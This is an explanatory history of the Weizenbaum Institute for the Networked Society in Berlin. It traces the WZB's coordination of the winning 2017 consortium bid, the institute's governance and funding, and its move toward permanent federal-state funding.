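# The WZB and the founding of the Weizenbaum Institute

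## How the Berlin-Brandenburg consortium won the German Internet Institute

The Weizenbaum Institute for the Networked Society, also called the German Internet Institute, is a research institute in Berlin that studies how digital technology changes society. Germany's Federal Ministry of Education and Research (since 2025 the Federal Ministry of Research, Technology and Space) has funded it since September 2017. A consortium of seven institutions from Berlin and the neighbouring state of Brandenburg set up the institute after winning a national competition. One of the seven, the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, led the bid and coordinated the consortium for the first three years, until a registered association took over.

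### The WZB and the internet before 2017

The WZB is a publicly funded social research institute outside the universities. It belongs to the Leibniz Association, an umbrella organisation of such institutes. It had already co-founded one internet institute before the competition. In 2011 the WZB, Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin and the Berlin University of the Arts founded the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), with a media research institute in Hamburg as cooperation partner, according to a notice on the science news service idw. Jeanette Hofmann, a political scientist at the WZB, was one of the HIIG's four research directors. In her editorial for the 2016 issue of the HIIG's annual magazine, *encore*, she called it the first German research institute dedicated to its subject.

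By 2017, Hofmann had spent just under two decades at the WZB studying which rules apply online and who should set them, according to a profile by Freie Universität Berlin. She headed the WZB project group "The Internet Policy Field". HIIG's *Publications Research Report encore 2016* (2016) lists her account of a workshop the group held in November 2015 on how policy fields form. The account's title, which translates as "From political conflict to policy field", reflects the group's approach. The group treated internet policy as an area of government still taking shape and wanted to compare it with others.

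Three of the seven later partners had already founded an internet institute together, and the person who would coordinate the new bid was helping to run it. Federal money set the new institute apart. Its founding directors describe it in the Weizenbaum-Institut's first annual report, the *Jahresbericht 2017–2018*, as the first federally financed institute for interdisciplinary basic research on digitalisation and social change.

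### What the government asked for

The Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats included a plan for a German internet institute in their coalition agreement for the parliament of 2013 to 2017, and the government took it up in its Digital Agenda 2014–2017. There it promised a publicly funded institute that would study the ethical, legal, economic and participatory aspects of the internet across disciplines. The institute was also meant to bring together the existing strengths of German research.

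Christina Brüning, a spokesperson for the research ministry, explained the ministry's reasoning in an interview for DW's *A German Internet Institute* (2017). She said Germany had research on the technical and social sides of digitalisation, but nobody had a comprehensive view across the disciplines. The ministry also wanted politicians to be able to use the results in their decisions.

The ministry published its funding guideline on 17 September 2015. Hagen (2015), in *Förderinfo vom 23.09.2015*, a newsletter on research funding from the University of Magdeburg, reprinted much of the text. It set five themes:

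- access, privacy and self-determination
- governance, regulation and law
- value creation, work and innovation
- education, skills and knowledge
- democracy, participation and civic engagement

Besides doing research, the ministry expected the institute to carry its findings into politics, business and society, for instance through parliamentary evenings and public events. The institute was also to host promising early-career researchers, try out new forms of teaching and act as a contact point for researchers across the country. It might also build up a pool of data for others to use. The guideline called this a "learning centre", meaning one that could take up new and even unusual topics as they arose.

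*Evaluierung des Weizenbaum-Instituts für die vernetzte Gesellschaft* (2020), by the Kommission zur Evaluierung des Weizenbaum-Instituts, eleven outside experts whom the ministry appointed to review the institute, states that the ministry deliberately kept the call open and gave no blueprint for structures or content. The only premise it mentions is that the new institute should complement existing ones with a technical focus. This slightly overstates the openness on content, since the guideline named five themes. It is accurate on structure, except that the guideline addressed existing institutions that could provide the necessary infrastructure and expressly welcomed bids that pooled the resources of several institutions in one place or region. A group of researchers hoping to start a free-standing institute from nothing was therefore badly placed, and a regional consortium was an obvious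 answer to the call.

### Five finalists and a jury

Bidders had until 29 February 2016 to submit an outline. The Karlsruhe consortium said its project began more than two years before the decision of May 2017, and so before the guideline came out. Bavaria founded a Munich Center for Internet Research at the Bavarian Academy of Sciences in December 2015, while the call was open.

Five consortia got through the first round. *Bayern weiter im Rennen um ein Deutsches Internet-Institut* (2016), published by the Bavarian state government (Bayerische Staatsregierung), lists their locations as Berlin, Munich, Bochum, Hanover and Karlsruhe. Each had six months to turn its outline into a detailed proposal. The Munich and Berlin bidders used the freedom the guideline gave them to propose different structures. Under the Munich bid, the Bavarian Academy of Sciences would have hosted the institute as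 a separately visible body, with universities and research institutes from all over Bavaria taking part. The Berlin bid spread the institute across seven partners, each of which would keep its own staff and its own share of the project.

An outside jury chose the winner. Brüning told DW that the ministry had looked for people who between them knew the social, technical, commercial and legal sides of digitalisation. The jurors included Viktor Mayer-Schönberger of the University of Oxford, Urs Gasser of Harvard, Katharina Borchert of the software company Mozilla and Constanze Kurz of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. On 23 May 2017 the ministry announced that Berlin had won.

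According to the evaluation commission, the Berlin-Brandenburg bid won because of the reputation of the people and institutions involved and its clear idea of what the institute was for. The commission gave weaker praise to the plans for knowledge transfer and early-career researchers, which it said the bid dealt with "adequately". It also liked the flexibility of the structure. Each of the five universities would create a new full professorship, and the holders would serve as directors of the institute. When a post fell vacant, a new appointment could bring in new ideas, so the institute would depend less on the profile of a few founding scholars. The commission thought this could be an advantage in a field that changes quickly.

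This account dates from three years after the decision. Because Mayer-Schönberger sat on both the jury and the commission, the commission was well placed to know the jury's reasons, but it was less detached from the choice than a panel of complete outsiders would have been.

Politicians and the winners put more weight on cooperation. In Freie Universität Berlin's release of 23 May, *German Internet Institute* (2017), Jutta Allmendinger, then president of the WZB, said the focus on social questions and the close work between so many institutions in the region had won over the jury. Michael Müller, Berlin's governing mayor, credited a clear strategy for the whole state. Berlin did promise a building, and together with Brandenburg it promised long-term support for the five professorships. But the commission does not list these offers among the deciding reasons, and the Munich and Karlsruhe bidders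 also had the support of their state governments.

### The seven partners and the WZB's part in the bid

The winning consortium covered economics, social science, political science, law, computer science and design. The universities advertised new professorships during the first year of funding, and the subjects of these posts are a good guide to what each university added.

| Partner | What it brought |
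|---|---|
| Freie Universität Berlin | Communication studies, with a professorship on digitalisation and participation; founding director Martin Emmer |
| Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin | Law, with a professorship in the law of the information society; founding director Axel Metzger |
| Technische Universität Berlin | Computer science, with a professorship on the internet and society; founding director Ina Schieferdecker, jointly with Fraunhofer FOKUS |
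| Berlin University of the Arts | Design, with a professorship called "Designing Digital Innovation" |
| University of Potsdam | Business informatics, with a professorship on social media and society |
| Fraunhofer FOKUS | Technical research on open communication systems |
| WZB | Social science, research on internet policy, and the coordination of the consortium |

The WZB led the preparation of the bid. The Social Democrats' parliamentary group (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion) stated in *Berlin wird Standort des neuen Internet-Instituts* (2017) that the consortium had developed its concept under the WZB's lead. The release from Freie Universität Berlin names Hofmann as the proposal's coordinator. Its only press contacts are Hofmann and the WZB's head of communications, so it very probably gives the WZB's own version of events. Neither text explains how the seven partners divided the drafting.

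The consortium's bid stayed close to the ministry's guideline in its choice of subjects and was more original in how it tied the institutions together. Four of the institute's six initial research areas correspond almost word for word to themes in the guideline: work and value creation, education and knowledge, democracy and participation, and governance. A fifth theme from the guideline, self-determination, became the question meant to unite the whole programme. The consortium added two areas, one on contracts and responsibility in digital markets and one on technological change. The institute's basic unit, a temporary research group of postdocs and doctoral students, also resembles the interdisciplinary postdoc groups the ministry had suggested.

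Neither Hofmann nor anyone else from the WZB became a founding director. The WZB instead influenced the young institute through its role as coordinator, which included running the central office.

### What the losing bidders did next

The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) had coordinated a bid by 80 researchers from nine institutions. In the release *Synergien nutzen*, KIT's president and the rector of the University of Mannheim called the result a pity, congratulated their colleagues in Berlin and said the jury had rated their own concept as outstanding. They planned to carry out parts of it anyway, building on an alliance between KIT and Mannheim on the social and economic effects of digitalisation, which had been receiving state money since 2016, €900,000 in all. *Using Synergies* (2017), the English version of the release, confirms that the state government of Baden-Württemberg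 had promised its support. But the state's science minister first wanted to examine how the concept could be fitted to the state's own questions.

Bochum has its own internet institute, the Center for Advanced Internet Studies (CAIS), which opened in early 2017, a few months before the decision, as a college for visiting researchers. CAIS's *Upgrade für die Digitalisierungsforschung* (2021) reports that the state of North Rhine-Westphalia gave it long-term funding from April 2021, with €2.1 million in the first year and €6 million a year planned from 2024. The plan included seven professorships and more than 60 staff. CAIS does not attribute the expansion to the lost competition, which took place four years earlier, so there is little basis for treating it as compensation for the loss.

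Relations between the rivals seem to have been good. In May 2017 the winners said they wanted to work with every institution that had taken part. By August 2024 the Weizenbaum Institute, CAIS and the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation were jointly supporting young researchers' careers, according to CAIS's *Working together for the next generation of scientists in digitalisation research* (2024). The HIIG, which was not one of the seven partners, welcomed the decision on the day it was announced and described itself as a network partner of the new institute (HIIG, 2017).

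### The start, the name and the money

Federal funding began on 15 September 2017, and the institute counts its funding years from that date. The ceremonial opening followed on 21 September in the concert hall of the Berlin University of the Arts, where research minister Johanna Wanka and Müller spoke. The evaluation commission gives the date of the opening as the founding of the institute, so both dates appear in accounts of its history. The first staff moved into offices in the institute's own building at Hardenbergstraße 32 in January 2018.

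In May the institute still had the working title "Internet-Institut für die vernetzte Gesellschaft". The Berlin University Alliance's *Guidelines for the Digital Transformation* (2017) records that the present name became public at the opening. Joseph Weizenbaum (1923–2008) was a German-American computer scientist whose 1966 program ELIZA let people converse with a computer in ordinary language. When he saw how much users confided to it, he became a determined critic of blind faith in computers. The institute took his name because his demand for a responsible use of technology matched its purpose. At the opening, Wanka praised him as "both expert and professional doubter".

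The ministry set a ceiling of €50 million for the first five years and approved somewhat less. The evaluation commission's second report, *Evaluierung des Weizenbaum-Instituts für die vernetzte Gesellschaft* (2022), gives the total as €45.9 million, with €24.5 million for the first three years and €21.4 million for the following two. Average annual funding therefore rose from roughly €8.2 million to €10.7 million, as one would expect for an institute that had to hire nearly all its staff in its first year. The commission's 2020 report gave €30 million as already approved, but the 2022 breakdown is more precise and covers all five years.

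Some sources give much larger figures. Berlin University Alliance's *Researching the Digital Revolution* (2017), for example, gives up to €50 million a year, five times the true ceiling. The state of Berlin paid separately for the premises, contributing about €5 million towards rent, conversion and equipment up to 2022.

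## The consortium model and the WZB as coordinator, 2017–2020

For its first three years the Weizenbaum Institute had a research programme and soon a building, but it was not a legal entity, so it could not employ anyone, hold a grant or sign a contract. Its seven partners did these things, each for its own part of the project, and the WZB coordinated them.

### A partnership without a legal personality

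The ministry funded the institute through seven grants, one for each partner. Each partner ran its own subproject, controlled its own budget, employed its own staff and reported to the agency that administered the funding for the ministry.

The partners formed an *Innen-GbR*, an internal partnership under German civil law. A GbR is the simplest legal form in which several parties can pursue a common purpose. An ordinary GbR can own property and make contracts, but an internal one exists only among its members and may not act in its own name towards outsiders. According to the evaluation commission, the institute had to point this out in all its printed and digital publications. It also could not apply for research grants, and any outside money its researchers won went to the partner concerned. By November 2019 only eight applications for follow-on projects could be credited to the institute,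 although raising money had not been a priority in the founding years.

The Weizenbaum Institute's *Annual Report 2017–2018* summarises two documents that governed how the partners worked together. The cooperation agreement of November 2017 committed each partner to the tasks and timetable in the joint project description. It also covered the appointment of directors, the rights to results and joint publications. The rules of procedure of February 2018 set the make-up and powers of the institute's committees.

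A doctoral student in the group on data as a means of payment, overseen by a law professor at Humboldt-Universität, would normally have had a contract with that university and a salary from its grant. But the state of Berlin paid for the building where the student worked, the WZB had installed the computer network, and the research question belonged to a programme that all seven partners shared.

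### What the WZB did as coordinator

The WZB's main task was to run the central office (*Geschäftsstelle*). Karin-Irene Eiermann, who had previously managed a cybersecurity research division at the Technical University of Darmstadt, took charge of it in January 2018. She was a WZB employee, as her colleagues usually were. The staff coordinated the partners, organised events and training for young researchers, dealt with the press and kept track of the administrative budget. Iris Cseke, the office's first consortium coordinator, had already coordinated the application.

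As host, the WZB employed the institute's central staff and provided an administration that could act in law. An internal partnership could not issue public tenders for furniture, computers and building work, so the WZB issued them. The central office prepared each purchase and the WZB's purchasing department carried it out. The WZB's IT department connected the workstations and telephones and set up the servers, the wireless network and the backups. Of the three IT administrators on site, two worked for the WZB and one for Technische Universität Berlin.

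Other partners also took on central work, especially at the start. Their press offices handled most of the media work in the first months, according to the German edition of the same Weizenbaum-Institut report. For example, Fraunhofer FOKUS worked with the central office to prepare and issue the press release on the first meeting of the institute's outside partners in January 2018. The central office did not have its own press team until May.

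The WZB kept the coordinating role until September 2020. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Annual Report 2019 / 2020* accordingly lists it as "previous coordinator".

### The building on Hardenbergstraße

The institute's permanent home was at Hardenbergstraße 32, not at the WZB. The lease began in October 2017, and the first staff moved in on 22 January 2018, while builders were still working on part of the space. Until then the institute had no offices of its own, so its existing staff presumably worked at the partner that employed them. The building did not have desks for every research group until 25 June 2018, by which time it offered 1,700 square metres and more than 110 workstations.

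In the meantime the partners lent their rooms for events. The institute met its outside partners at Fraunhofer FOKUS in January and at Freie Universität in April. It held its first symposium at Technische Universität in May and its first public lecture at Humboldt-Universität in July.

By March 2020 the state of Berlin had promised €6,883,038 for the premises, which the evaluation commission breaks down as follows:

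- €1,043,000 to convert and equip the first floor (2017–2018)
- €3,907,585 for rent and running costs on the first floor (2017–2022)
- €650,973 to convert, equip and run the ground floor (2019–2020)
- €1,281,480 for rent and service charges on the ground floor (2019–2026)

The two sums for the first floor make up the roughly €5 million promised at the start. The rest paid for an expansion needed as the staff grew, including a large event space that was finished at the end of 2019 and also served as a common room.

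Sharing a building mattered more for this institute than for most because its staff had seven different employers. Several people the commission interviewed thought the building gave the institute an identity. The groups worked in the same corridors but in separate rooms, and for a long time they had no larger open area where they could meet.

### Where the WZB's authority ended

The WZB ran the office, but the board of directors (*Direktorium*) made the academic decisions. At first the board consisted of the three founding directors, Martin Emmer (Freie Universität), Axel Metzger (Humboldt-Universität) and Ina Schieferdecker (Technische Universität and Fraunhofer FOKUS). They were responsible for the research strategy and could set up or close research groups in agreement with the principal investigators, the senior academics who oversaw the groups. Eiermann led the institute in administrative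 and technical matters, but needed the directors' consensus. She met them every week and signed the first annual report with them. For a year and a half, the WZB had no higher position in the institute than hers.

That changed on 3 April 2019, when a board with one seat for each partner took over. The Weizenbaum-Institut's *Jahresbericht 2018/2019* (2019) introduces its members:

| Partner | Director in April 2019 | Field |
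|---|---|---|
| Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin | Herbert Zech, managing director | Law |
| Berlin University of the Arts | Sascha Friesike, deputy | Digital innovation |
| Freie Universität Berlin | Barbara Pfetsch, deputy (interim) | Communication studies |
| Technische Universität Berlin | Manfred Hauswirth (interim) | Distributed information systems |
| University of Potsdam | Hanna Krasnova (interim) | Business informatics |
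| Fraunhofer FOKUS | Ina Schieferdecker | Software engineering |
| WZB | Martin Krzywdzinski | Sociology of work |

Only two of the five new professorships had been filled at that point, by Zech and Friesike. The three interim directors served until their universities made appointments. By early 2020 Christoph Neuberger had taken the seat of Freie Universität and Bettina Berendt that of Technische Universität, while Potsdam was still recruiting. Schieferdecker left for a post in the research ministry, which funded the institute, and Hauswirth moved to the Fraunhofer seat. Krzywdzinski, who led a WZB research group on globalisation, work and production, held his seat permanently. The WZB was now one of seven partners with a say in academic strategy.

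The board of trustees (*Kuratorium*) stood above the directors and had ten members: the heads of the seven partner institutions or their representatives, two officials from the research ministry and one from the state of Berlin. The ministry appointed the chair. The trustees advised on strategy and decided on changes to the rules of procedure and on extending the directors' terms. Jutta Allmendinger sat on the board as president of the WZB, with the same standing as the university presidents.

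The strongest limit on the WZB was financial. It could organise, propose and remind, but it could not make another partner pay. Each partner had full control of its own budget, and nobody could move funds from one partner to another. If the institute needed something outside the original plan, it often had to ask the partners for help.

### Twenty groups and one programme

The research programme was supposed to unite the seven subprojects into one institute. Its six areas shared the theme of self-determination and were divided among 20 research groups. One or sometimes two principal investigators oversaw each group, which had a postdoctoral leader and several doctoral students, usually from different disciplines.

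Two WZB researchers oversaw three of the groups. Krzywdzinski oversaw the group on work in highly automated processes. Jeanette Hofmann, who had coordinated the proposal, oversaw one on democracy and digitalisation and another on quantification and social regulation. Florian Butollo, who led Krzywdzinski's group, was also an expert member of the German parliament's commission of inquiry on artificial intelligence, which began in September 2018.

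Some projects involved more than one partner. Krzywdzinski's group and a group on education and training studied whether autonomous production systems change how teams solve problems. Sociologists, psychologists and business informatics researchers worked on this together, running experiments in an industrial laboratory at the University of Potsdam. Four other groups, including Hofmann's group on quantification, held a series of workshops and prepared a joint paper on what different disciplines mean by "algorithm". In other projects, a psychologist and several lawyers designed icons to make privacy policies easier to understand, and a group on the transnational public sphere examined right-wing digital news networks in Europe and the United States.

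The programme also changed over time. Group 20 was called "Criticality of Software-based Systems" in the 2018 organisation chart. A year later its title referred to AI-based systems instead, a change the evaluation commission counted among the first adjustments to the research agenda. The institute also set up a 21st group, on the reorganisation of knowledge practices, and planned to reduce the six areas to four.

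The institute recruited quickly. After one year it had 120 staff, including 19 group leaders, 54 doctoral students and about 30 student assistants. On 1 September 2019 it had 183. The administrative staff grew more slowly, from 17 to 22.

The partners' collaboration is harder to measure. The annual report for 2018/2019 lists 235 publications, twice as many as the year before, but only 17 involved more than one partner. That is a low share for an institute whose purpose was to combine disciplines. It probably understates the amount of interdisciplinary work, since many groups combined disciplines internally and recruitment had delayed the start of some. The commission, which visited in January 2020, was favourably impressed by the collaboration both within and between groups.

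### Spending in the first half of 2019

The commission could not work out what each research area cost, because funding was allocated by partner and every area contained projects from more than one partner. But it could show what each partner spent between January and June 2019.

| Partner | Spending | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| WZB | €783,374 | 24.2% |
| Fraunhofer FOKUS | €635,240 | 19.6% |
| Freie Universität Berlin | €475,504 | 14.7% |
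| Berlin University of the Arts | €421,584 | 13.0% |
| Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin | €421,520 | 13.0% |
| University of Potsdam | €286,859 | 8.9% |
| Technische Universität Berlin | €209,037 | 6.5% |
| Total | €3,233,118 | |

The WZB spent the most, about 24% of the total. Its lead over Fraunhofer FOKUS is probably larger than it looks, because Fraunhofer reported its full costs, including general overheads. The table leaves out the €429,884 in flat-rate supplements that the ministry paid to partners on top of their project money.

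The commission classes all of the WZB's €3,233,118 as research spending and lists the central office and the premises separately, at €662,061 together. If these costs were separated accurately, the WZB ranked first because of its research rather than the central office. WZB researchers oversaw three of the 20 groups, or 15%, but the WZB accounted for almost a quarter of the spending. Its groups may have been larger or more expensive, or the WZB may have booked coordination costs to its own subproject.

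The commission calculated that administration took 19% of all spending, excluding the flat-rate supplement. This covers the office and premises, €36,000 for the agency that managed the grants, and €60,460 for the evaluation itself. Without the last two items, which paid for supervising the institute rather than running it, the share is about 17%. None of these figures can be doubled to give a total for 2019, because the partners did not spend evenly over the year.

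### The arguments for a consortium

The institute's leaders defended the model on practical grounds. A new institute needs payroll, purchasing, legal advice, libraries and computer systems before it can do much research, and the partners already had them. The planners relied so heavily on the partners' resources that they gave the central office only a small budget. Doctoral students could use all the partners' libraries and training courses, including those offered by the WZB's office for research funding and career development. The leaders also argued that a consortium could pool expertise that no single partner had.

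The evaluation commission considered two other ways of organising the institute. One was an *An-Institut*, which is attached to a single existing institution. A person involved in the project told the commission that this would have brought the institutions together less closely and would probably have produced less interdisciplinary work. It also would not have helped cooperation in the Berlin University Alliance, a partnership of the city's large universities.

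The point about regional cooperation is convincing almost by definition, but the one about disciplines is weaker. The Oxford Internet Institute belongs to a single university and has an interdisciplinary master's degree in social data science. The Weizenbaum Institute could not offer such a degree because it did not belong to one university.

The alternative was to found an association at the outset, with the seven partners as members. All doctoral students and postdocs would then have worked under the same collective pay agreement, and they might have identified more strongly with the institute. But another interviewee pointed out that the association would have had to build a complete research administration from scratch, which would have been laborious and risky. The speed of recruitment lends this some support, since an association without a personnel department would probably have been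 unable to hire about 120 people in its first year.

Interviewees preferred purely public money for the Weizenbaum Institute because of the kind of research it did. The Einstein Center Digital Future, another Berlin research centre, had about €38 million for six years from private sponsors, the state and research institutions. The ministry had ruled out an ordinary funding programme for the Weizenbaum Institute because such programmes address well-defined problems in particular fields, and it wanted an institute that could explore.

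Most of this testimony came from people who had a stake in the consortium, and the judgements on the two alternatives each rest on a single anonymous interview. But the commission also spoke to outsiders, and its 34 interviews showed broad agreement that a consortium was a suitable way to start the institute but not to fund it in the long run.

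## Permanent funding and the partners' remaining influence

In December 2019 the institute gained a legal personality through a new registered association, the Weizenbaum-Institut e.V., whose members are the seven partners. In September 2020 the association took over the institute's administration from the WZB. It could now hire people and sign contracts in its own name, but it still depended on two- or three-year project grants from the research ministry. It was the eighth recipient of these grants, alongside the seven founding partners, which kept their own. The research groups stayed with the partners for another two years.

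At the end of 2022 the institute had 139 staff, including student assistants, all on fixed-term contracts, according to the Wissenschaftsrat's *Stellungnahme zum Weizenbaum-Institut für die vernetzte Gesellschaft* (2024). The Wissenschaftsrat, or German Science and Humanities Council, advises the federal and state governments on research policy.

Since September 2022 the association has been able to apply for outside grants itself, but these have not made it much less dependent on the ministry. It spent just under €9 million in 2025, according to the Weizenbaum-Institut's annual report (*Jahresbericht 2025*). Of this, 90% came from federal project funding, 5% from the state of Berlin and 5% from outside grants. Some of the outside grants are also federal. In 2022, when the partners still managed these grants, the federal government provided 80% of the grant money.

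### Two routes considered in 2021

The ministry's plan allowed for ten years of project funding, with a five-year build-up phase, split into three years and then two, followed by a five-year establishment phase. After that the institute would need another source of money. According to the evaluation commission, its leaders considered two options while drafting a strategy paper in 2021. One was funding under Article 91b of the German constitution, which lets the federal government and the states jointly support research of more than regional importance. The other was admission to the Leibniz Association, to which the WZB belongs.

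By October 2021 the partners had chosen to work together permanently and had committed themselves to this in a draft cooperation agreement. The intended funders were the research ministry and the state of Berlin. Brandenburg, home of the University of Potsdam, joined the plan later. In May 2022 Berlin requested a review by the Wissenschaftsrat on behalf of all three governments.

The choice of a separate agreement fits the partners' wish to keep their consortium. The funders could write its rules around seven partners in two states, whereas a Leibniz institute joins a system with common procedures. The Wissenschaftsrat later supported the three-way arrangement, which it called a new path and thought suited to the institute's individual form of organisation.

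### The 2022 review and the next grant

The institute had to show that it mattered beyond Berlin, whichever route it took. The evaluation commission therefore made national importance a central criterion of its second review, which it completed in February 2022. It also considered whether a permanent institute was realistic by the standards of the Wissenschaftsrat and the Leibniz Association.

The ministry could continue the project funding if the review was favourable, and it did so. The first establishment phase began on 15 September 2022 and was due to last three years. The ministry provided €11.1 million in project funding in 2022 and about €12 million a year by 2025, which suggests a total of roughly €33 million to €36 million for the phase.

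The new phase changed the association more than the 2020 handover did. The members added research to the purposes in its statutes. The old research groups closed as planned after five years, and 16 new ones replaced them, nine at the association and seven at the partners. The association also got the new Weizenbaum Digital Science Center, which runs shared research services such as an annual survey on political participation.

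### The Wissenschaftsrat's verdict

The Wissenschaftsrat reviewed the institute almost on schedule. A working group visited on 15 and 16 November 2023, and the council adopted its statement on 19 April 2024. The council found the institute's development impressive and its research of high quality, with some very innovative combinations of disciplines. It said that the institute's work was "beyond doubt" of more than regional importance, as joint federal-state funding requires.

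Much of the council's advice on organisation would loosen the partners' hold. It wanted the institute to:

- define more clearly what the association and the partners may each decide
- base all seven directors at the association and pay them from the institute's own funds
- tie the principal investigators more closely to the association
- present itself more firmly as an independent institution, so that outsiders would not take it for a loose network

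The council expected these changes to give the institute's leaders more time and more freedom to start projects outside the partners' own research agendas. It also called for permanent jobs, particularly in administration, technical support and research services, and for planning beyond the five-year life of a research group.

Three days later, the Weizenbaum Institute published *Science Council confirms* (2024), in which administrative director Ricarda Opitz called the review "an important milestone". Berlin's state government, the Senat von Berlin, went further in its *Entwurf einer Verwaltungsvereinbarung zwischen der Bundesrepublik Deutschland, dem Land Brandenburg* (2026), telling the state parliament that the council had recommended permanent funding without reservation. The council did support permanent funding, but it also asked the funders to report within three years on how they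 had carried out its recommendations.

The institute has begun to act on some of them. In 2025 it started drawing up criteria for long-term employment and looking for candidates among its staff. It also introduced a system for recording research output across disciplines. *Forschung für die vernetzte Gesellschaft*, a briefing paper the institute filed in the German parliament's lobby register, gives its target for outside grants as 20% of the budget. The institute was still far from that in 2025.

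### Why permanent funding did not start in 2026

In 2021 the partners hoped for permanent funding starting in 2026. The institute's briefing paper gives an earlier date, 15 September 2025, the planned end of the first establishment phase. It attributes the delay to the dispute over the federal budget and the early parliamentary election of February 2025.

The institute applied instead for the last two years of project funding that the rules allowed. Even this was uncertain for a time, because parliament had not yet passed the 2025 federal budget. The research ministry had to ask the finance ministry for permission to approve the grant early. Approval came in July 2025, and the second establishment phase runs from October 2025 to October 2027.

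The briefing paper also set out a new timetable. The Joint Science Conference, in which the federal and state governments coordinate research funding, was to approve the permanent arrangement on 28 November 2025. But the agreement was still a draft, with blank spaces for the dates and signatures, when the Senate sent it to Berlin's parliament in January 2026. It would take effect only once all three governments had signed it and the conference had agreed.

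In its annual report for 2025, the institute still described permanent funding as a goal. Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's project page on the second establishment phase, *Weizenbaum Institute for the Networked Society*, also describes it as one. In August 2026 the Weizenbaum-Institut (2026) added an entry titled "Why Germany needs the Weizenbaum Institute" to the lobby register, so it was evidently still making its case to politicians. The entry does not show how far the agreement had got. As of December 2026, the institute is still on its final project grant, which has about ten months left.

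### What Berlin and Brandenburg would pay

The draft provides for up to €15 million a year once the institute reaches its full size. The institute had justified this sum partly by citing the Wissenschaftsrat's advice to employ all the directors and hire more support staff. The federal government would pay half. Berlin would pay 10% as the host state, and the two states would divide the remaining 40% according to how many of the seven partners each has.

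| Funder | Approximate project funding per year | Share under the draft | Maximum per year under the draft |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Federal government | €12 million | 50% | €7.5 million |
| Berlin | €1.3 million | 44.3% | €6.6 million |
| Brandenburg | none before 2026 | 5.7% | €0.9 million |

The total would rise only modestly, but Berlin would pay a much larger share. The federal contribution would fall by more than a third, while Berlin's would grow about fivefold. Berlin expects to budget for the higher amount from 2028, when the institute also plans to start its new research programme. The federal government would continue its project funding until the permanent funding began, which should cover the last months of 2027.

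The states' shares depend on the number of partners, so a change in the association's membership would affect public budgets. If the WZB left, for example, Berlin would have five of six partners instead of six of seven, and Brandenburg's maximum contribution would rise from about €857,000 to €1 million a year without a new agreement.

Permanent funding would give the institute much more security than a project grant, but it would come with conditions. The three governments would approve the institute's budget and cover the gap between its eligible spending and its income, provided their parliaments made the money available. Any of them could withdraw at the end of a calendar year by giving two years' notice. If the other two could not agree on how to continue, the institute would receive closing payments for two years, at 80% and then 70% of its previous core grant, and the government that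 had withdrawn would have to pay its share.

Outside experts would review the institute every six years, starting in 2030. The Wissenschaftsrat had asked for longer gaps between reviews because its own review was the institute's third in six years. The first of the new reviews would still come only about two years after permanent funding began.

### What the partners can still decide

The draft cooperation agreement of October 2021 made the association the institute's legal home and gave it its own administrative and academic leadership. It left the association to settle some practical questions with each partner separately, such as whether principal investigators would work for the institute on partial leave or as a second job. The partners evidently concluded the agreement, because the Wissenschaftsrat described it in 2024 as the basis of their work together.

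The partners have kept a formal say in the institute. They are the association's only members and make up its general meeting, which is formally its highest body. They also sit on the board of trustees with the institute's government funders, the research ministry, Berlin and Brandenburg. This board mainly advised the old consortium, but it now supervises the executive board, which runs the institute from day to day. The trustees must consent to major decisions on strategy, money and staff, and they have a say in changes to the research programme.

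The seven directors shape the research programme and coordinate its main areas. The association chooses each director jointly with one partner, so neither can choose a director alone. Universities do this through a joint appointment to a professorship, and the WZB and Fraunhofer use a similar procedure. The board of trustees formally appoints the directors for five years and can reappoint or dismiss them.

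Salaries and teaching duties also bind the institute's senior academics to the partners. At the end of 2022, project funding from the ministry fully covered the posts of only four of the seven directors. The partners paid the nine other principal investigators in full, and these professors kept all their duties at the partner institutions. Under the cooperation agreement, the directors' teaching is meant to fall from an average of 4.5 hours a week to two, and the partners are meant to release them from other work. The Wissenschaftsrat thought the rules on such relief needed more detail before the institute became permanent.

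The leadership has changed little. The seven directors listed in January 2026 had all served on the board by early 2020. The structure around them may change more, as the board of trustees set up a committee in November 2025 to adapt and simplify the association's statutes for a permanent institute.

### The WZB today

The WZB is one of the association's seven members and has a seat on the board of trustees. Martin Krzywdzinski, who became the WZB's director in 2019, is still on the board of directors. He also belongs to the four-member executive board, with Opitz, Christoph Neuberger and Sascha Friesike. His current research group, on working with artificial intelligence, is part of the association.

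The WZB houses one of the 16 groups, "Technology, Power and Domination". Clara Iglesias Keller leads it, and Jeanette Hofmann, who coordinated the original bid, oversees it. Each of the five universities also has one group. Fraunhofer FOKUS has had none since October 2025, when its group on digitalisation and open science moved to the association, bringing the association's total to ten.

The WZB also remains the tenant of the institute's offices at Hardenbergstraße 32, more than five years after it stopped coordinating the institute. The Weizenbaum-Institut says this is because it still depends on project funding. The rent was €803,000 in 2025, and Berlin paid most of it directly to the WZB. The association's own accounts therefore show only €136,000 for rent and related costs.

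Permanent funding would probably end much of the WZB's role in the institute. The institute could not pass any of the money on to a partner, so the WZB's research group would have to join the association, as the institute intends, or find other funds. The reason for the WZB's tenancy would disappear. The institute also plans to replace the three directors on the executive board with one full-time academic head, so Krzywdzinski would lose his seat there unless he took that post. The WZB would still belong to the association, have a seat among the trustees and help choose one of the seven directors, unless the new statutes change those rights as well.
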